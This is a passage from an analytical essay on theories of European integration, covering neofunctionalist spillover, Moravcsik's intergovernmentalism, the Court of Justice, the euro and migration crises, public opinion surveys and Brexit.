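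Sandholtz and Stone Sweet make the same charge against Moravcsik. If European institutions do what powerful governments want, that confirms his theory, and if they don't, he can reply that governments made the institutions independent so that they could enforce agreements. Even if the charge is right, it doesn't make neofunctionalism any easier to test.

A theory that lists several possible outcomes is testable only if it also specifies when to expect each one, which Nicoli tries to do. If states need to stop each other from cheating or free-riding, he expects spillover, because an independent body can enforce the rules. If the matter is close to the core of national sovereignty and people have little sense of a common identity, he expects spill-around, with national vetoes. He considers spillback likely when carrying on as before is unsustainable and states would lose more by integrating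 further than by undoing some integration.

Nicoli's own results show how hard it is to keep to such rules. By his reasoning, a common fund for dealing with failing banks should have been spill-around, since it makes countries share risks. He classes it as spillover because banks, not taxpayers, paid into it. That is sensible, but he offers the explanation after the event, and a theory can't be tested if it gains an exception whenever it gets a case wrong. He also wrote down his conditions when the crisis they were meant to explain was largely over.

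The requirement that decision-makers find the pressure compelling can be misused in a similar way. Transport was strongly linked to an important goal, yet governments did not act for decades. This counts heavily against Haas's early belief that spillover is automatic. A defender of the later theory could say that ministers never found the pressure compelling, but that explanation is circular if the only evidence for it is their failure to act. The Amsterdam case is better evidence because the Council's lawyers gave their warning before the governments decided.

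Some observations would count against the theory however its defenders explained them. Schmitter accepts that something would be wrong with it if a central institution gained authority without any earlier rise in tension, cross-border lobbying or efforts by its own officials. Sandholtz and Stone Sweet predict that common rules will come sooner and go further in sectors with more cross-border exchange. They report that this happened, with rules for the internal market developing first. If sectors with little exchange had moved just as fast, their version of the theory would have been wrong.

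These are real tests, but they share a weakness. As Nicoli acknowledges, neofunctionalists usually leave out cases where integration failed to happen. A researcher who studies only the steps that governments took will nearly always find some pressure behind them. A fairer test would list neighbouring tasks, rate how strong each link was and how seriously officials took it at the time, and then follow all the tasks, including those that governments never integrated. If strongly linked tasks were no more likely to come under common rules than weakly linked ones, functional spillover would not be driving integration.

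## How far did European authority grow, and who drove it?

European history offers a rough version of that fairer test because it includes large plans that failed. In April 1951 six governments signed the treaty that pooled their coal and steel. In May 1952 the same six signed a treaty to create a European Defence Community, with a joint army that would include West German soldiers. France had proposed the plan because the United States wanted West Germany to rearm, and French ministers preferred German units in a European army to a separate German one. But on 30 August 1954 the French National Assembly refused to take the treaty further, and West Germany later joined NATO, the American-led military alliance, instead.

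This failure is weak evidence against Haas, since nothing about running coal mines had created a need for a joint army. It fits better with the political scientist Stanley Hoffmann's 1966 claim that integration works in economic matters but comes to a standstill when it reaches "high politics", such as defence (as summarised by Hooghe and Marks, 2019, in *Grand theories of European integration in the twenty-first century*).

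Haas's main evidence was the Treaty of Rome (1957), because he thought the common market had grown out of the integration of coal and steel. Moravcsik disagrees. Monnet wanted to integrate energy and transport next, the sectors most closely linked to coal and steel, but plans for nuclear energy and transport soon stalled. The common market succeeded, although Monnet had repeatedly asked leaders such as Konrad Adenauer, the German chancellor, to drop the customs union on which it rested. Moravcsik attributes its success to a change in world trade. Industrial countries had once exchanged manufactured goods for raw materials from poorer countries, but had begun to sell those goods mainly to each other. If he is right, the common market met a need that earlier integration had not created.

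In 1965 the Commission tried the kind of package deal that Haas admired. It offered France secure funding for farm subsidies, but tied this to an independent income for the Community and more budget powers for the Parliament. President de Gaulle disliked the second half of the deal and the majority voting that the treaty would introduce in January 1966. France kept its ministers away from the Council for about seven months, in what became known as the empty chair crisis. The governments ended it by noting France's view that, when a country's very important interests were at stake, they should keep talking until everyone agreed. For almost twenty years afterwards, they mostly behaved as if each had a veto. The Community kept all its policy areas, but found it harder to make decisions in them.

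Haas declared in 1975 that theories of regional integration were obsolete in western Europe. But Sandholtz and Stone Sweet point out that, by his own evidence, the Community had taken on more tasks since its founding and the overall level of political integration had not fallen. They also report that trade within the Community, court cases, legislation and European lobby groups all grew steadily through the 1960s and 1970s, even though the treaties had stalled. Haas later withdrew his verdict. By 2004, according to Moravcsik, he was arguing that neofunctionalism hardly differed from its main rival.

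The Single European Act of 1986 restored majority voting for most of the laws the single market required. Moravcsik thinks the Commission and the Parliament have rarely changed what governments agree in major bargains, but he makes an exception for parts of the single market project, which Jacques Delors led as president of the Commission. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 created the euro. It also added foreign policy, policing and immigration to the EU's work, under separate procedures that let governments keep their vetoes. In 2005, French and Dutch voters rejected a treaty that would have given the EU a formal constitution. Governments then moved most of its contents into the Lisbon Treaty, which took effect in 2009. The new treaty extended majority voting again, gave the Parliament an equal say over most laws, and set out for the first time how a member could leave.

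### Measuring the growth

Researchers quantify this history by scoring each policy area at several dates. They look at scope, which is how many areas the EU decides in, and depth, which is how much decision power it has in each. Leon Lindberg and Stuart Scheingold published early scores in 1970 and Schmitter extended them in 1996, on a five-point scale from "all decisions national" to "all decisions European". In 2015 Arjan Schakel, Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks built on both to estimate the EU's involvement in 28 policy areas, combining scope and depth.

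A combined score can hide the difference that matters most for central power, so Börzel (2005) scored separately how far a matter had moved to the European level and which procedure Europe then used to decide it. She calls the procedures "scope", but they correspond to depth here. Kollárik uses a three-level version of her scale. At the lowest level, governments decide, usually unanimously, and the common institutions play a minor part. The middle level is the EU's ordinary way of making laws. At the highest level, a European body can act alone, as the European Central Bank does when it sets interest rates.

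Börzel found that internal and external security lagged far behind all other policy areas until the Maastricht Treaty. Both then moved to the European level to a similar degree. But governments gradually brought justice and home affairs under the EU's ordinary procedures, while they kept control of foreign and defence policy. Measured by scope alone, the two areas would look much the same, even though a single government could still block a foreign policy decision.

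Moravcsik's 2005 survey found that European authority had barely grown in other areas, including taxation, welfare, health care, pensions, education and most policing. In 1988 Delors had predicted that within ten years 80% of economic legislation, and perhaps of social and tax legislation, would come from the EU. Moravcsik cites studies that put the EU's share of national rule-making at between 10 and 20%. The EU's budget equalled about 2% of what national and local governments spent, whereas the American federal government accounted for 70% of public spending in the United States. These figures are a useful check on Delors's prediction, but a count of rules gives a rule on jam labelling the same weight as the creation of a currency. *Beyond the Community Method* describes an EU that had become a state in monetary policy but remained an international organisation in most other economic policy.

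Another defect of treaty-based scores is that they stay flat between treaties, although the EU passes laws every year. In *An ever-closer union?*, Nanou, Zapryanova and Toth tried to fix this by surveying 245 academic specialists. Each chose one of nine policy areas and rated, from 0 to 10, how far powers in that area had passed to the EU. Most rated every five-year period between 1957 and 2014, and a small paid group rated every year.

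The specialists' scores for European authority generally rose across the nine areas and followed the treaty-based scores fairly closely until about 2000. After that, the specialists' scores were lower. The gap is widest with Schmitter's scores, which were partly based on forecasts of Maastricht's effects. Nanou and colleagues suggest that integration fell short of those forecasts once it became more controversial, or that specialists notice political resistance that doesn't appear in treaty texts. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, formal authority may have grown faster than real authority.

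The survey is better evidence for the general trend than for any ranking of policy areas. When specialists in the same area rated the effect of the treaties, the standard deviation of their answers averaged 2.35 points. With about 27 specialists per area, the standard error of an area's average is roughly $2.35/\sqrt{27} \approx 0.45$, so a difference of less than about 1.3 points between two areas could easily be chance. The specialists also gave all their ratings in a single survey, so they judged the early treaties in retrospect.

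### Governments as authors of the treaties

None of these scores shows who caused the growth. Moravcsik argues that national governments did, a theory he calls liberal intergovernmentalism. Hooghe and Marks describe it in three steps. First, each government decides what it wants, under pressure from powerful groups at home, chiefly firms. Governments then bargain, and the one that needs a deal least has the most influence over its terms. Finally, they give common institutions just enough authority to make sure everyone keeps the bargain.

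The last step explains why a government might deliberately create a body it cannot control. Suppose two countries agree to stop subsidising their steelmakers. Each would gain by cheating while the other complied, so they let an independent body investigate them both. The body would be useless to both if either could overrule it. Each country loses some control over its own subsidies and gains some over its neighbour's.

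Moravcsik's best evidence is how little governments' aims changed, since their positions should have shifted if integration remade what they wanted. France and Germany disagreed over industrial trade for four decades, with Britain on Germany's side. He also thinks governments foresaw most of the supposedly unintended effects. One example is the common agricultural policy, which guaranteed farmers high prices and became notorious for its surpluses and cost. Moravcsik argues that ministers knew it would lead to overproduction, although scholars have often described it as a trap that governments walked into. Ministers rejected expert advice to lower subsidies because doing so was unpopular, above all in Germany.

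### What happened between the treaties

Pierson (1994), in *The Path to European Integration*, concedes much of this. He thinks that governments are the strongest players in Europe at any given moment and that they pursue their own interests. But he objects that a theory built on a few great bargains looks only at single moments, and so misses how governments gradually lose control over time.

His fullest example is equal pay. Article 119 of the Treaty of Rome required states to ensure equal pay for men and women doing equal work. France had wanted common social rules, but Germany had not. Germany prevailed, the article allowed France to save face, and nobody expected it to have any effect. It went unused for almost twenty years. In the 1970s ministers wanted an easy way to respond to the growing women's movements, so they passed several directives, which are EU laws that each state must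 write into its own law. The officials who negotiated them later told the researcher Catherine Hoskyns that they had had no idea how much force the provisions would have. The more conservative governments that came to power after 1980 were reluctant to pass more directives, but the Court of Justice continued to apply the existing ones. States had to rewrite their social security laws, and companies had to change how they employed women.

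Pierson identifies four causes in cases like this. Politicians care more about the next election than about their successors' freedom of action. Laws on complicated subjects have effects that no one can fully predict. Governments change, and new ones inherit rules they would not have adopted. Firms and citizens make plans that depend on the rules, so scrapping the rules becomes more disruptive every year.

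Pierson argues that when governments learn from a surprise, they mostly apply the lesson to new treaties, because the old ones are so hard to change. Amending a treaty takes unanimity, so a ruling based on a treaty article survives as long as one government wants to keep it. Suppose each of $n$ governments has an independent probability $q$ of wanting to reverse a ruling. The chance that all of them do is $q^n$. If $q$ is 0.9, it is 53% with six members, 28% with twelve and 6% with 27. Ordinary EU laws are somewhat easier to amend, but the Commission normally has to propose the change.

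Governments are not really independent of each other, and a big enough shock can unite them. In 1990 the Court ruled in the *Barber* case that the principle of equal pay also covered company pensions. Applying the ruling to earlier years of service might have cost up to £40 billion in Britain and 35 billion marks in Germany. After heavy lobbying, all twelve governments added a protocol to the Maastricht Treaty that limited the backdating but left the principle in place, and the Court accepted it.

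People can benefit when their governments lose control. In 1984 an Irish parliamentary committee concluded that, after farmers, employed women had probably gained more from Community membership than anyone else in the country. The Community had brought them maternity leave, protection against dismissal during pregnancy, and an end to the rule that kept married women out of some jobs.

Moravcsik replies that equal treatment is one of a handful of examples that scholars constantly reuse, all of them marginal to the EU's main business. He is right that a few striking cases cannot show how often governments lose control. But Pierson, like Sandholtz and Stone Sweet, complains that Moravcsik's side can also explain almost any outcome after the event. The most informative cases are therefore those where governments recorded what they wanted beforehand.

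### The Court of Justice

In one such case, Dutch customs charged Van Gend en Loos, a Dutch transport company, a duty of 8% on a chemical it imported from West Germany. The duty had previously been 3%, and the Treaty of Rome forbade member states to raise duties on each other's goods. But the treaty was an agreement between states, and states had normally decided for themselves what effect such agreements had in their own courts. The Dutch, Belgian and German governments argued that the company could not rely on it. In 1963 the Court held that it could, because the treaty gave individuals rights that national judges had to protect, a principle lawyers call direct effect.

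The next year Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer, refused to pay an electricity bill of less than 2,000 lire. He had owned shares in a power company that Italy nationalised, and he claimed the nationalisation broke the treaty. Italy had passed the nationalisation law after joining the Community, and under Italian doctrine the later law prevailed. The Court ruled in *Costa v ENEL* that Community law took priority over national law, even laws passed later. Sandholtz and Stone Sweet stress that the treaty nowhere expressly authorised either doctrine, and that the Court adopted them "despite the declared opposition of Member State governments".

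Both cases reached the Court through the reference procedure:

1. A person or company sues in a national court and invokes European law.
2. If the meaning of that law is unclear, the national judge can ask the Court of Justice to interpret it. A court of last resort generally must.
3. The Court of Justice answers the question of interpretation.
4. The national judge applies the answer and decides the case.

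The last step gives the procedure much of its strength, because a government that wants to ignore the result has to defy its own country's judges. Direct effect also let many more people start the process. Before 1963, enforcement depended mainly on the Commission or another government bringing a case. Afterwards, any importer who hired a lawyer could bring one. It is as if the five hospitals had promised not to charge each other's patients extra, and the system had then ruled that any patient could enforce the promise.

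In *Europe Before the Court* (1993), Anne-Marie Burley and Walter Mattli call the Court the "dark horse" of European integration and explain its rise with neofunctionalist ideas. Alter (2009) sums up the neofunctionalist account as a liberal story, in which integration succeeds by appealing to individuals' self-interest. Companies sued to save money. Lower-court judges gained the power to set aside national statutes, which many of them had never had. The Court gained cases and influence, and because it presented its rulings as technical readings of a text, politicians paid little attention until the doctrines were well established. The Court's rules also helped, because its judges decide by simple majority and publish neither votes nor dissents, so a government cannot tell whether the judge it nominated voted against it.

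Other political scientists reply that governments could have ignored rulings or changed the treaty, so the Court went only as far as they would tolerate. Lisa Martin, whom Pierson quotes, argues that close supervision takes a lot of effort, so sensible governments will leave an agent alone if it already adjusts its behaviour to what they would accept. A lack of intervention may therefore mean that governments have no control, or that their control is working well.

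Governments came to accept the Court's doctrines. Of the EU's 27 members, 21 joined after *Costa*, when the rulings were already public. In a declaration attached to the Lisbon Treaty, governments described the priority of EU law as settled. National judges took longer in some countries. France's highest administrative court did not give the Treaty of Rome priority over later French statutes until 1989.

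But this acceptance is weaker evidence than it looks, because overturning a doctrine required unanimity, so one could survive even if almost every government regretted it. Governments' earlier arguments are better evidence, and three of the six founding members had argued against direct effect. The Court also sometimes established rules that governments had blocked. Sandholtz and Stone Sweet report that after France and Britain blocked proposed directives on subjects such as pregnancy and company pensions, the Court read the core of those proposals into the treaty and an existing directive. An agent carefully anticipating governments' wishes would be unlikely to do this.

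The two sides are closer on the Court than their dispute suggests. Pierson quotes Moravcsik writing in 1993 that the Court's decisions "clearly transcend what was initially foreseen and desired by most national governments". In 2005 Moravcsik still treated the Court as the rare area where neofunctionalist claims had consistently held up. He attributed this to unusual conditions: independent national courts with a reason to cooperate, a Court that favoured integration, many litigants with money at stake, and governments that could not respond quickly. He warned against generalising from the Court to the rest of the EU. His warning is reasonable as a point about how often such cases occur, but the Court is still important because its doctrines gave legal force to much of what governments agreed elsewhere.

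### Banks and online platforms

In the same article, published shortly before the French and Dutch votes of 2005, Moravcsik predicted that the EU's basic structure would stay stable in the medium term. Governments have not substantially revised the treaties since Lisbon, so in that sense he was right. But European institutions have gained a good deal of power within that structure, and two recent studies examine how.

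Kollárik applies his neofunctionalist model to the banking union, which the euro area began to build in 2012. Banks lent across borders, but each country supervised and rescued its own. Weak banks and indebted governments then weakened each other further, because governments borrowed to save banks that held their bonds. The European Central Bank now supervises euro-area banks together with national authorities, and a common system handles banks that fail. The third part, common deposit insurance, is still missing, although many economists recommended it. Kollárik concludes that spillover explains the move to central supervision and that political resistance explains why the union remains incomplete.

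The case doesn't distinguish between the two theories very well. Moravcsik could describe the same events as a bargain in which governments delegated the powers needed to save the euro, but not the part that might have made one country's banks pay for another country's depositors.

Heidebrecht (2025), in *Digital Policy as a Driver of Integration*, compares two more cases. The EU's general data protection law, which has applied since 2018, leaves enforcement to national authorities, and this led to bottlenecks. Two laws passed in 2022 gave the Commission a much stronger role. Under the Digital Services Act, it supervises the largest online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. Under the Digital Markets Act, which limits how dominant platforms may treat competitors, fines can reach 10%, or 20% for repeated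 offences. Both the Commission and some national governments had argued for central enforcement. Germany and France had tried national laws and found them too limited. Ireland, where several of the big technology companies have their European headquarters, was sceptical.

Heidebrecht finds less spillover in the pandemic recovery fund that the EU set up in 2020. For the first time the Commission borrowed on a large scale to give states grants as well as loans, and at least a fifth of the money had to go to digital projects. The Commission gained influence over national budgets, but the breakthrough came when Germany backed France against four thriftier governments, which is the kind of bargaining Moravcsik would expect.

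Heidebrecht chose digital regulation partly because spillover was especially likely there, so the case cannot show how common spillover is. The study's six interviewees all worked in or around the EU's institutions and parties in Brussels, and none represented a national government. They may have seen the Commission's efforts more clearly than national governments' calculations. Even so, the platform laws are a good example of spillover that governments could foresee. They already knew that national enforcement worked badly, and they voted for central enforcement.

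### How much of the growth was chosen?

National governments chose most of the expansion of European authority into new policy areas. They signed the treaties that added these areas, and they refused or delayed many others. Whatever pressure they faced, no European institution could have created the euro or the recovery fund without their agreement.

Governments chose only some of the growth in depth. They chose majority voting, an independent central bank and, recently, direct supervision of banks and platforms. But the Court established direct effect and the priority of European law, which some governments had opposed and others had not expected. These two doctrines also made governments' later agreements more binding, because private parties as well as other states could enforce them.

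Whether later acceptance made up for this depends on what each government knew and what else it could have done. Before Britain joined in 1973, its parliament passed an act requiring British judges to apply Community law, even when it conflicted with British statutes. The British government may have felt that it had little choice with such a large market next door, but it knew the terms. When Dutch ministers signed the Treaty of Rome in 1957, no court had yet ruled on the treaty's effect in national courts. That ruling came six years later, in a case the Dutch government lost to a transport company.

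## What stops the process or reverses it?

A government bound by rules it did not expect can refuse the next step or try to undo an earlier one. Two crises in the 2010s gave EU governments reasons to do both. In the euro crisis they gave European institutions more power, while in the migration crisis they mostly acted on their own. *European Integration (Theory) in Times of Crisis* (Schimmelfennig, 2017) compares the two crises to find out why the responses differed.

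The euro crisis began in the United States, where a housing bubble burst in 2007. European banks lost money, governments borrowed to rescue them, and by 2010 investors doubted that Greece and several other countries could repay their debts. Euro members shared a central bank but had no common means of rescuing a bank or a government, and the treaty prohibited bailouts. The migration crisis peaked in 2015, when wars in Syria, Iraq and Afghanistan helped double the number of asylum-seekers in the EU to almost 1.3 million. Schengen countries had ended passport checks between them, but each still guarded its own stretch of the outer border. Under the Dublin rules, the country where asylum-seekers first arrived normally had to process their claims, and Greece and Italy could not cope.

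Schimmelfennig chose these crises because they were so alike. Each began with a shock from outside that exposed gaps governments had left when they set up the system. Governments then fought over who should pay. In the euro crisis, Germany and other northern creditors opposed the indebted south. In the migration crisis, the countries where refugees arrived or settled wanted to spread them across the EU, and most of the others refused. Both crises also dominated politics at home, where trust in the EU fell and anti-EU parties gained votes. Features that the crises shared cannot by themselves explain why they ended so differently:

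| | Euro crisis | Migration crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing the burden | A permanent fund can lend up to €500 billion to members in trouble | Governments agreed once to relocate 160,000 refugees, had moved fewer than 10% of them by April 2017, and rejected permanent quotas |
| Control over members | The EU checks national budgets in advance, and members must have balanced-budget rules | Governments refused to let the EU send border guards without the host country's consent |
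| Central bodies | The European Central Bank supervises large banks and has bought indebted members' bonds | The border and asylum agencies got more money and staff but still only assisted national authorities |
| Retreat | Cyprus and Greece restricted movements of money, but nobody left the euro | Several states brought back border checks, and some kept extending them |

The migration crisis did lead to more integration, but slowly and after the emergency had passed. Frontex, the EU's border agency, grew from 309 staff in 2015 to more than 2,100 in 2023. In 2024 the EU adopted rules that oblige every member to help the countries where migrants arrive, though a government may pay instead of accepting people.

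### What a breakdown would have cost

Schimmelfennig attributes the difference mainly to interdependence. Northern banks had lent heavily to the south, partly because the euro made such lending look safe. If France and Germany had refused to rescue the indebted countries, they would have had to rescue their own banks. Abandoning the euro looked even worse. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS estimated that leaving would cost a weaker member 40–50% of its GDP in the first year, and a strong one such as Germany 20–25%. By contrast, the most pessimistic of three studies put the cost of ending the Schengen system at 0.2% of GDP a year.

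This matters for bargaining because a government weighs the cost of a concession against the expected cost of a breakdown. Suppose a concession would cost it $c$, a breakdown would cost it $D$, and it thinks holding out would cause a breakdown with probability $p$. It should concede if $pD > c$. If the concession would cost 1% of GDP and a breakdown 20%, it should concede when it thinks the risk is above 5%. If a breakdown would cost 0.2% a year, or 2% over ten years, it should hold out unless it thinks the risk is above 50%. A country off the migration routes had even less reason to concede, since it would not have to deal with the refugees whatever happened.

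The central institution's capacity also mattered. In July 2012 Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. His promise calmed the markets for longer than the rescue fund had, because investors believed that the bank had both the money and the independence to act. The border and asylum agencies had neither. Governments could also retreat more easily in the migration crisis, because the Schengen code lets them bring back border checks temporarily. The euro has no procedure for suspending membership, and the only legal way out is to leave the EU.

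Moravcsik's theory can explain the bargains in both crises, as Schimmelfennig acknowledges. But it takes the governments' strong interest in saving the euro as given, whereas neofunctionalists can trace that interest to the earlier decision to create the currency. This is evidence that taking a step can make it damaging to reverse, which creates pressure to take another.

The comparison can't separate the effects of interdependence and central capacity, because both were high in one crisis and low in the other. The costs are forecasts, and the euro figures are untested because no country has left the euro.

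The pandemic tested Schimmelfennig's argument again in 2020, three years after he published it. Governments closed borders without waiting for each other, as they had in 2015. But they also agreed on a €750 billion recovery fund, because they faced a recession deeper than that of the euro crisis. The Commission already had some power to borrow, which helped it become the borrower. In the same emergency, governments acted alone where this did them little harm and jointly where a breakdown would have been damaging. This fits Schimmelfennig's explanation well, although the fund is officially temporary.

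### Failing forward

The euro crisis did not end with one large reform. Jones, Kelemen and Meunier (2021), in *Failing forward?*, describe a repeating cycle:

1. Governments that want different things agree on the little that the least willing will accept, so the new institution lacks something it needs.
2. The gap causes a crisis or makes one worse.
3. Going back would be very costly, so governments give the institution more power, but again only as much as the least willing will accept.
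4. The repaired institution still has a gap, which may cause the next crisis.

In December 2011, the European Central Bank offered banks cheap long-term loans. This seemed to stabilise the markets for Spanish and Italian government debt, but it tied the banks and their governments more closely together and contributed to a new crisis the following summer. Governments then agreed on common bank supervision, partly so that the rescue fund could put money directly into weak banks and their governments would not have to borrow. When Cypriot banks got into trouble in 2013, governments ruled out using the fund this way.

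The cycle offers one possible explanation for the friction in the hospitals' table, since each step is only half built. It also combines two theories that scholars usually treat as rivals. Moravcsik's bargaining explains why each agreement is modest, and spillover explains why another follows. According to Jones and colleagues, many leaders knew at the time that their repairs would not last but could not get agreement on anything better, so short-sightedness is not the whole explanation.

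Jones and colleagues expect the cycle mainly when a crisis is severe, affects many countries and is unlike anything leaders have dealt with before. The EU must already have enough power in the area for its institutions to build on, but not so much that there is nothing left to transfer. Undoing the arrangement must also be costly. Greece and Cyprus accepted years of austerity to stay in the euro, and even sceptical creditors preferred to keep them in.

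The cycle has not worked everywhere. Hungary's government began to weaken the independence of the courts in 2010, and Poland's did so after 2015. The EU can suspend a member's voting rights for this, but only if all the other members first agree that it has committed a serious breach, and the two governments were ready to protect each other. Hooghe and Marks point out that both countries kept to the rules of the single market, so the dispute posed no economic threat to the others. The Commission and the Court of Justice used other powers instead, and in 2018 Poland reinstated judges it had removed. But governments did not give the EU the stronger powers that seemed necessary.

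The theory also defines "forward" broadly. Jones and colleagues count admitting new members as a possible step forward, and they accept that integration can deepen while national authorities take over more enforcement, so it is easy to find progress after a crisis. Only transfers of authority to the centre are relevant to the worry about central power, and those are less common.

### Did Germany hold the EU together?

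In *Trends in European political (dis)integration*, Webber (2019) thinks that theories of interdependence exaggerate how far circumstances constrain politicians. He adapts an argument by the economic historian Charles Kindleberger, who blamed the Great Depression partly on the lack of a country willing to stabilise the world economy. Such a country leads in setting the rules, pays more than its share in a crisis and persuades others to follow. In Europe in the 2010s, only Germany could have played that role.

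Webber compares four crises. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Germany consulted its partners, led the negotiations and bore a large share of the cost of sanctions. The EU stayed united but gained no new powers. In the migration crisis, Germany accepted many refugees but made its main decisions with little consultation, and other states refused to follow. When Britain tried to renegotiate its membership before its 2016 referendum, Germany kept a low profile. It feared that letting Britain limit immigration from other members would unravel the single market, and it preferred a smaller, closer union to a larger, looser one. Britain then voted to leave.

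The euro crisis does not fit this pattern. Germany insisted on austerity and was slow to pay, yet this was the only one of the four crises to produce closer integration. Webber's explanation is that the European Central Bank stabilised the eurozone, so no state had to.

Webber's account therefore conflicts less with Schimmelfennig's than it first appears to. The one crisis that moved power to the centre is the exception to Webber's theory, and he explains it by the strength of a central institution. Interdependence also matters in his account of the migration crisis, where the governments that refused refugees could defy Germany because, unlike Greece, they didn't need an urgent loan. Leadership may help to explain whether a union survives a shock, but it explains less about whether the union's institutions gain authority.

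### When voters object

Governments and central bankers are the main actors in all these accounts. Hooghe and Marks think this picture fits only the first decades of European integration. Most people then had no strong views on integration and left it to governments, officials and interest groups, which political scientists call a permissive consensus. But the Maastricht Treaty extended the EU's powers into matters that touch national identity, and the arguments moved into elections, referendums and party meetings. Hooghe and Marks call the result a constraining dissensus, in which the public is divided and a government negotiating in Brussels has to worry about losing votes at home.

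Their theory is called postfunctionalism because they do not assume that a practical need for cooperation will prevail. A common asylum system might work better than 27 separate ones, but voters who think of themselves only as French or Hungarian may still reject it. Parties can win votes by turning a technical question into one about who belongs to the nation. Neofunctionalists had also expected people to take more interest in integration as it advanced, but they thought this interest would help it along.

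Events in 2015 fit the theory. Webber reports that the share of EU citizens who named immigration as one of the EU's two most important problems rose from 38% in spring to 58% in autumn. By that winter, parties hostile to the EU, refugees or Muslims led the polls in six member states. The German and Swedish governments, which had at first welcomed refugees, tightened their rules.

The euro crisis is harder for postfunctionalists to explain, because the public was angry then too and integration still advanced. Hooghe and Marks reply that public anger affected the form integration took. Governments ruled out common taxes and spending, which voters would have noticed, and presented the crisis as a technical matter for unelected bodies such as the central bank. If they are right, public opposition stops some transfers of power but may steer others towards the institutions that voters can least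 easily influence.

The more the EU did in a policy area, the more people's views on that area affected their opinion of the EU as a whole. *Fifty Years of Public (Dis)Satisfaction with European Governance* (Van der Veen 2016) found this using five surveys from 1962 to 2010 that asked which matters Europe should decide. The answers changed surprisingly little, and the EU expanded as often into areas where people wanted it as into areas where they did not. This suggests that people did not turn against the EU simply because it moved into areas where they didn't want it. Someone who never wanted a European welfare policy had no reason to dislike the Community of 1970, which hardly had one, but might well dislike the EU of 2010.

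### Forty years of surveys

Guiso and colleagues tried to measure how integration itself affected public support. They used Eurobarometer, the Commission's regular opinion survey, for the 15 countries that had joined by 1995. Their data run from 1973 to 2013, although the longest series, on whether people consider their country's membership "a good thing", stops in 2012.

Support generally rose until 1991, when more than 80% of people in the southern countries, 61% in the central ones and 59% in the northern ones thought membership was good. Most of the increase came from countries that had been sceptical at first, such as Britain, where only 36% had approved in 1973. People seemed to like integration more after they had lived with it, as Monnet had hoped.

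Support then fell from 1992 to 1997, after the Maastricht Treaty, and again after ten mostly eastern European countries joined in 2004, with the second fall concentrated in the south. After the euro crisis began, southern support dropped further, from 54% to 44%, and the south, once the most enthusiastic region, became the least enthusiastic.

Each survey questioned different people, so Guiso and colleagues grouped respondents by age, sex, nationality, education and job, and compared each group's average answers before and after an event. Groups whose support for membership fell between 1992 and 1993 also tended to become less supportive of the single market, the single currency and a European government. This suggests that people were reacting to integration and not just to a bad year. But the treaty, a currency crisis and the completion of the single market all fell within twelve months,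 so the surveys can't fully separate their effects.

By contrast, southern Europeans' support for the euro stayed around 60% during the crisis, while their trust in the European Central Bank fell from 64% in 2008 to 24% in 2013. Guiso and colleagues used a standard formula to estimate which interest rate would have suited each country's inflation and unemployment. Trust in the bank fell more where its actual rate was further from that estimate, but support for the euro did not fall with it. People apparently blamed the central bank rather than the currency.

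In Britain, Denmark and Sweden, which had kept their own currencies, support for the euro fell from 61% to 43%. People who already used the euro may have kept supporting it partly because they feared what would happen if their countries left.

Guiso and colleagues argue that Monnet's method works on unwilling voters only if they do not foresee where it leads. They quote George Ball, who worked with Monnet, as saying that Monnet saw "the very irrationality of this scheme" as a source of pressure. Because it made little sense to pool coal and steel alone, governments would have to pool more. They also suggest that officials prefer to push ahead where voters know least, so that support is high before a step and falls once people see the results. In 1992, for instance, 63% of people in the southern countries expected the single market to be a good thing. A year later, only 42% thought it brought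 more advantages than disadvantages.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the two surveys used different questions. Disappointment doesn't prove deception either, since people can misjudge a policy that its supporters described honestly. Still, the surveys show that support can fall after a step and that governments can continue anyway. Guiso and colleagues concluded in the mid-2010s that Europeans wanted neither to integrate further nor to reverse integration.

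They also noted that unemployment and borrowing costs could account for the latest fall, which might therefore be reversible. By 2013, trust in the EU had dropped to 20% in the south and to between 35% and 37% elsewhere in the 15 countries, but the fall has since mostly reversed. In spring 2025, trust stood at 52% across the EU, the highest level since 2007, according to the European Commission's *Eurobarometer shows record high trust in the EU* (2025). It slipped to 48% that autumn, according to *Europeans see strong benefits from EU membership*, and was back at 51% in spring 2026. The spring 2026 survey, summarised in The Brussels Times' *Survey shows record support for EU membership as security threats grow*, also found that 74% of people in the EU and 82% in the euro area supported the euro.

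These averages cover a different group of countries from the original 15, and opinion varies widely within the group. In a spring 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 79% of Swedes and 68% of Germans had a favourable opinion of the EU, compared with 61% of Italians, 59% of Spaniards and 46% of Greeks. Pew's question differs from the one about membership, so these percentages are not directly comparable with those from 2012. But the south has clearly not become the EU's most enthusiastic region again, and most Greeks still have an unfavourable view.

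Public opinion has sometimes slowed integration, but it has not consistently opposed it, and on some issues it now favours further steps. Eurobarometer (2026) found that eight in ten people wanted a common security and defence policy, an area of "high politics" where Hoffmann had expected integration to stop.

### Britain leaves

Britain showed that a member could reverse the whole process for itself when it left the EU in January 2020 and the single market at the end of that year. Shortly before the referendum of June 2016, Moravcsik had predicted that Britain would not leave the EU under "any circumstances", whatever the result, because its economy was so closely tied to its neighbours'. In 2016 the EU bought 43% of Britain's exports and supplied 53% of its imports.

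Hooghe and Marks trace the referendum to party politics. The prime minister, David Cameron, promised it to stop voters defecting to the anti-EU UK Independence Party and to quiet rebels among his own Conservatives. He expected to win. The two sides hardly answered each other during the campaign, because Remain campaigners talked about economic damage while Leave campaigners talked about self-government and immigration.

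Earlier integration had also helped create the opposition. Jones and colleagues cite research by the political scientist Lisa Conant on the rights of EU citizens who live in other member states. Governments had left these rights incomplete, and judges extended them when people went to court. This is the usual pattern of failing forward, but in Britain resentment of the results strengthened the campaign to leave. The same steps can make leaving harder while also making more people want to leave.

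The price of leaving was substantial. The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster, has assumed that the new trading relationship will eventually leave productivity about 4% lower than if the country had stayed. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2025 that Brexit had already reduced GDP by 6–8%. Both figures depend on a guess about how Britain would have done inside the EU, but they are large enough to count as a real exit cost. They are also far below the forecasts for the euro:

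| Arrangement | Estimated cost of leaving or ending it | What members did |
|---|---|---|
| Schengen area | At most 0.2% of GDP a year | Several suspended it in part |
| EU membership for Britain, which was outside Schengen and the euro | About 4% of productivity in the long run, or 6–8% of GDP by 2025 | Britain left |
| Euro | 20–25% of GDP in the first year for a strong member, 40–50% for a weak one | Nobody left |

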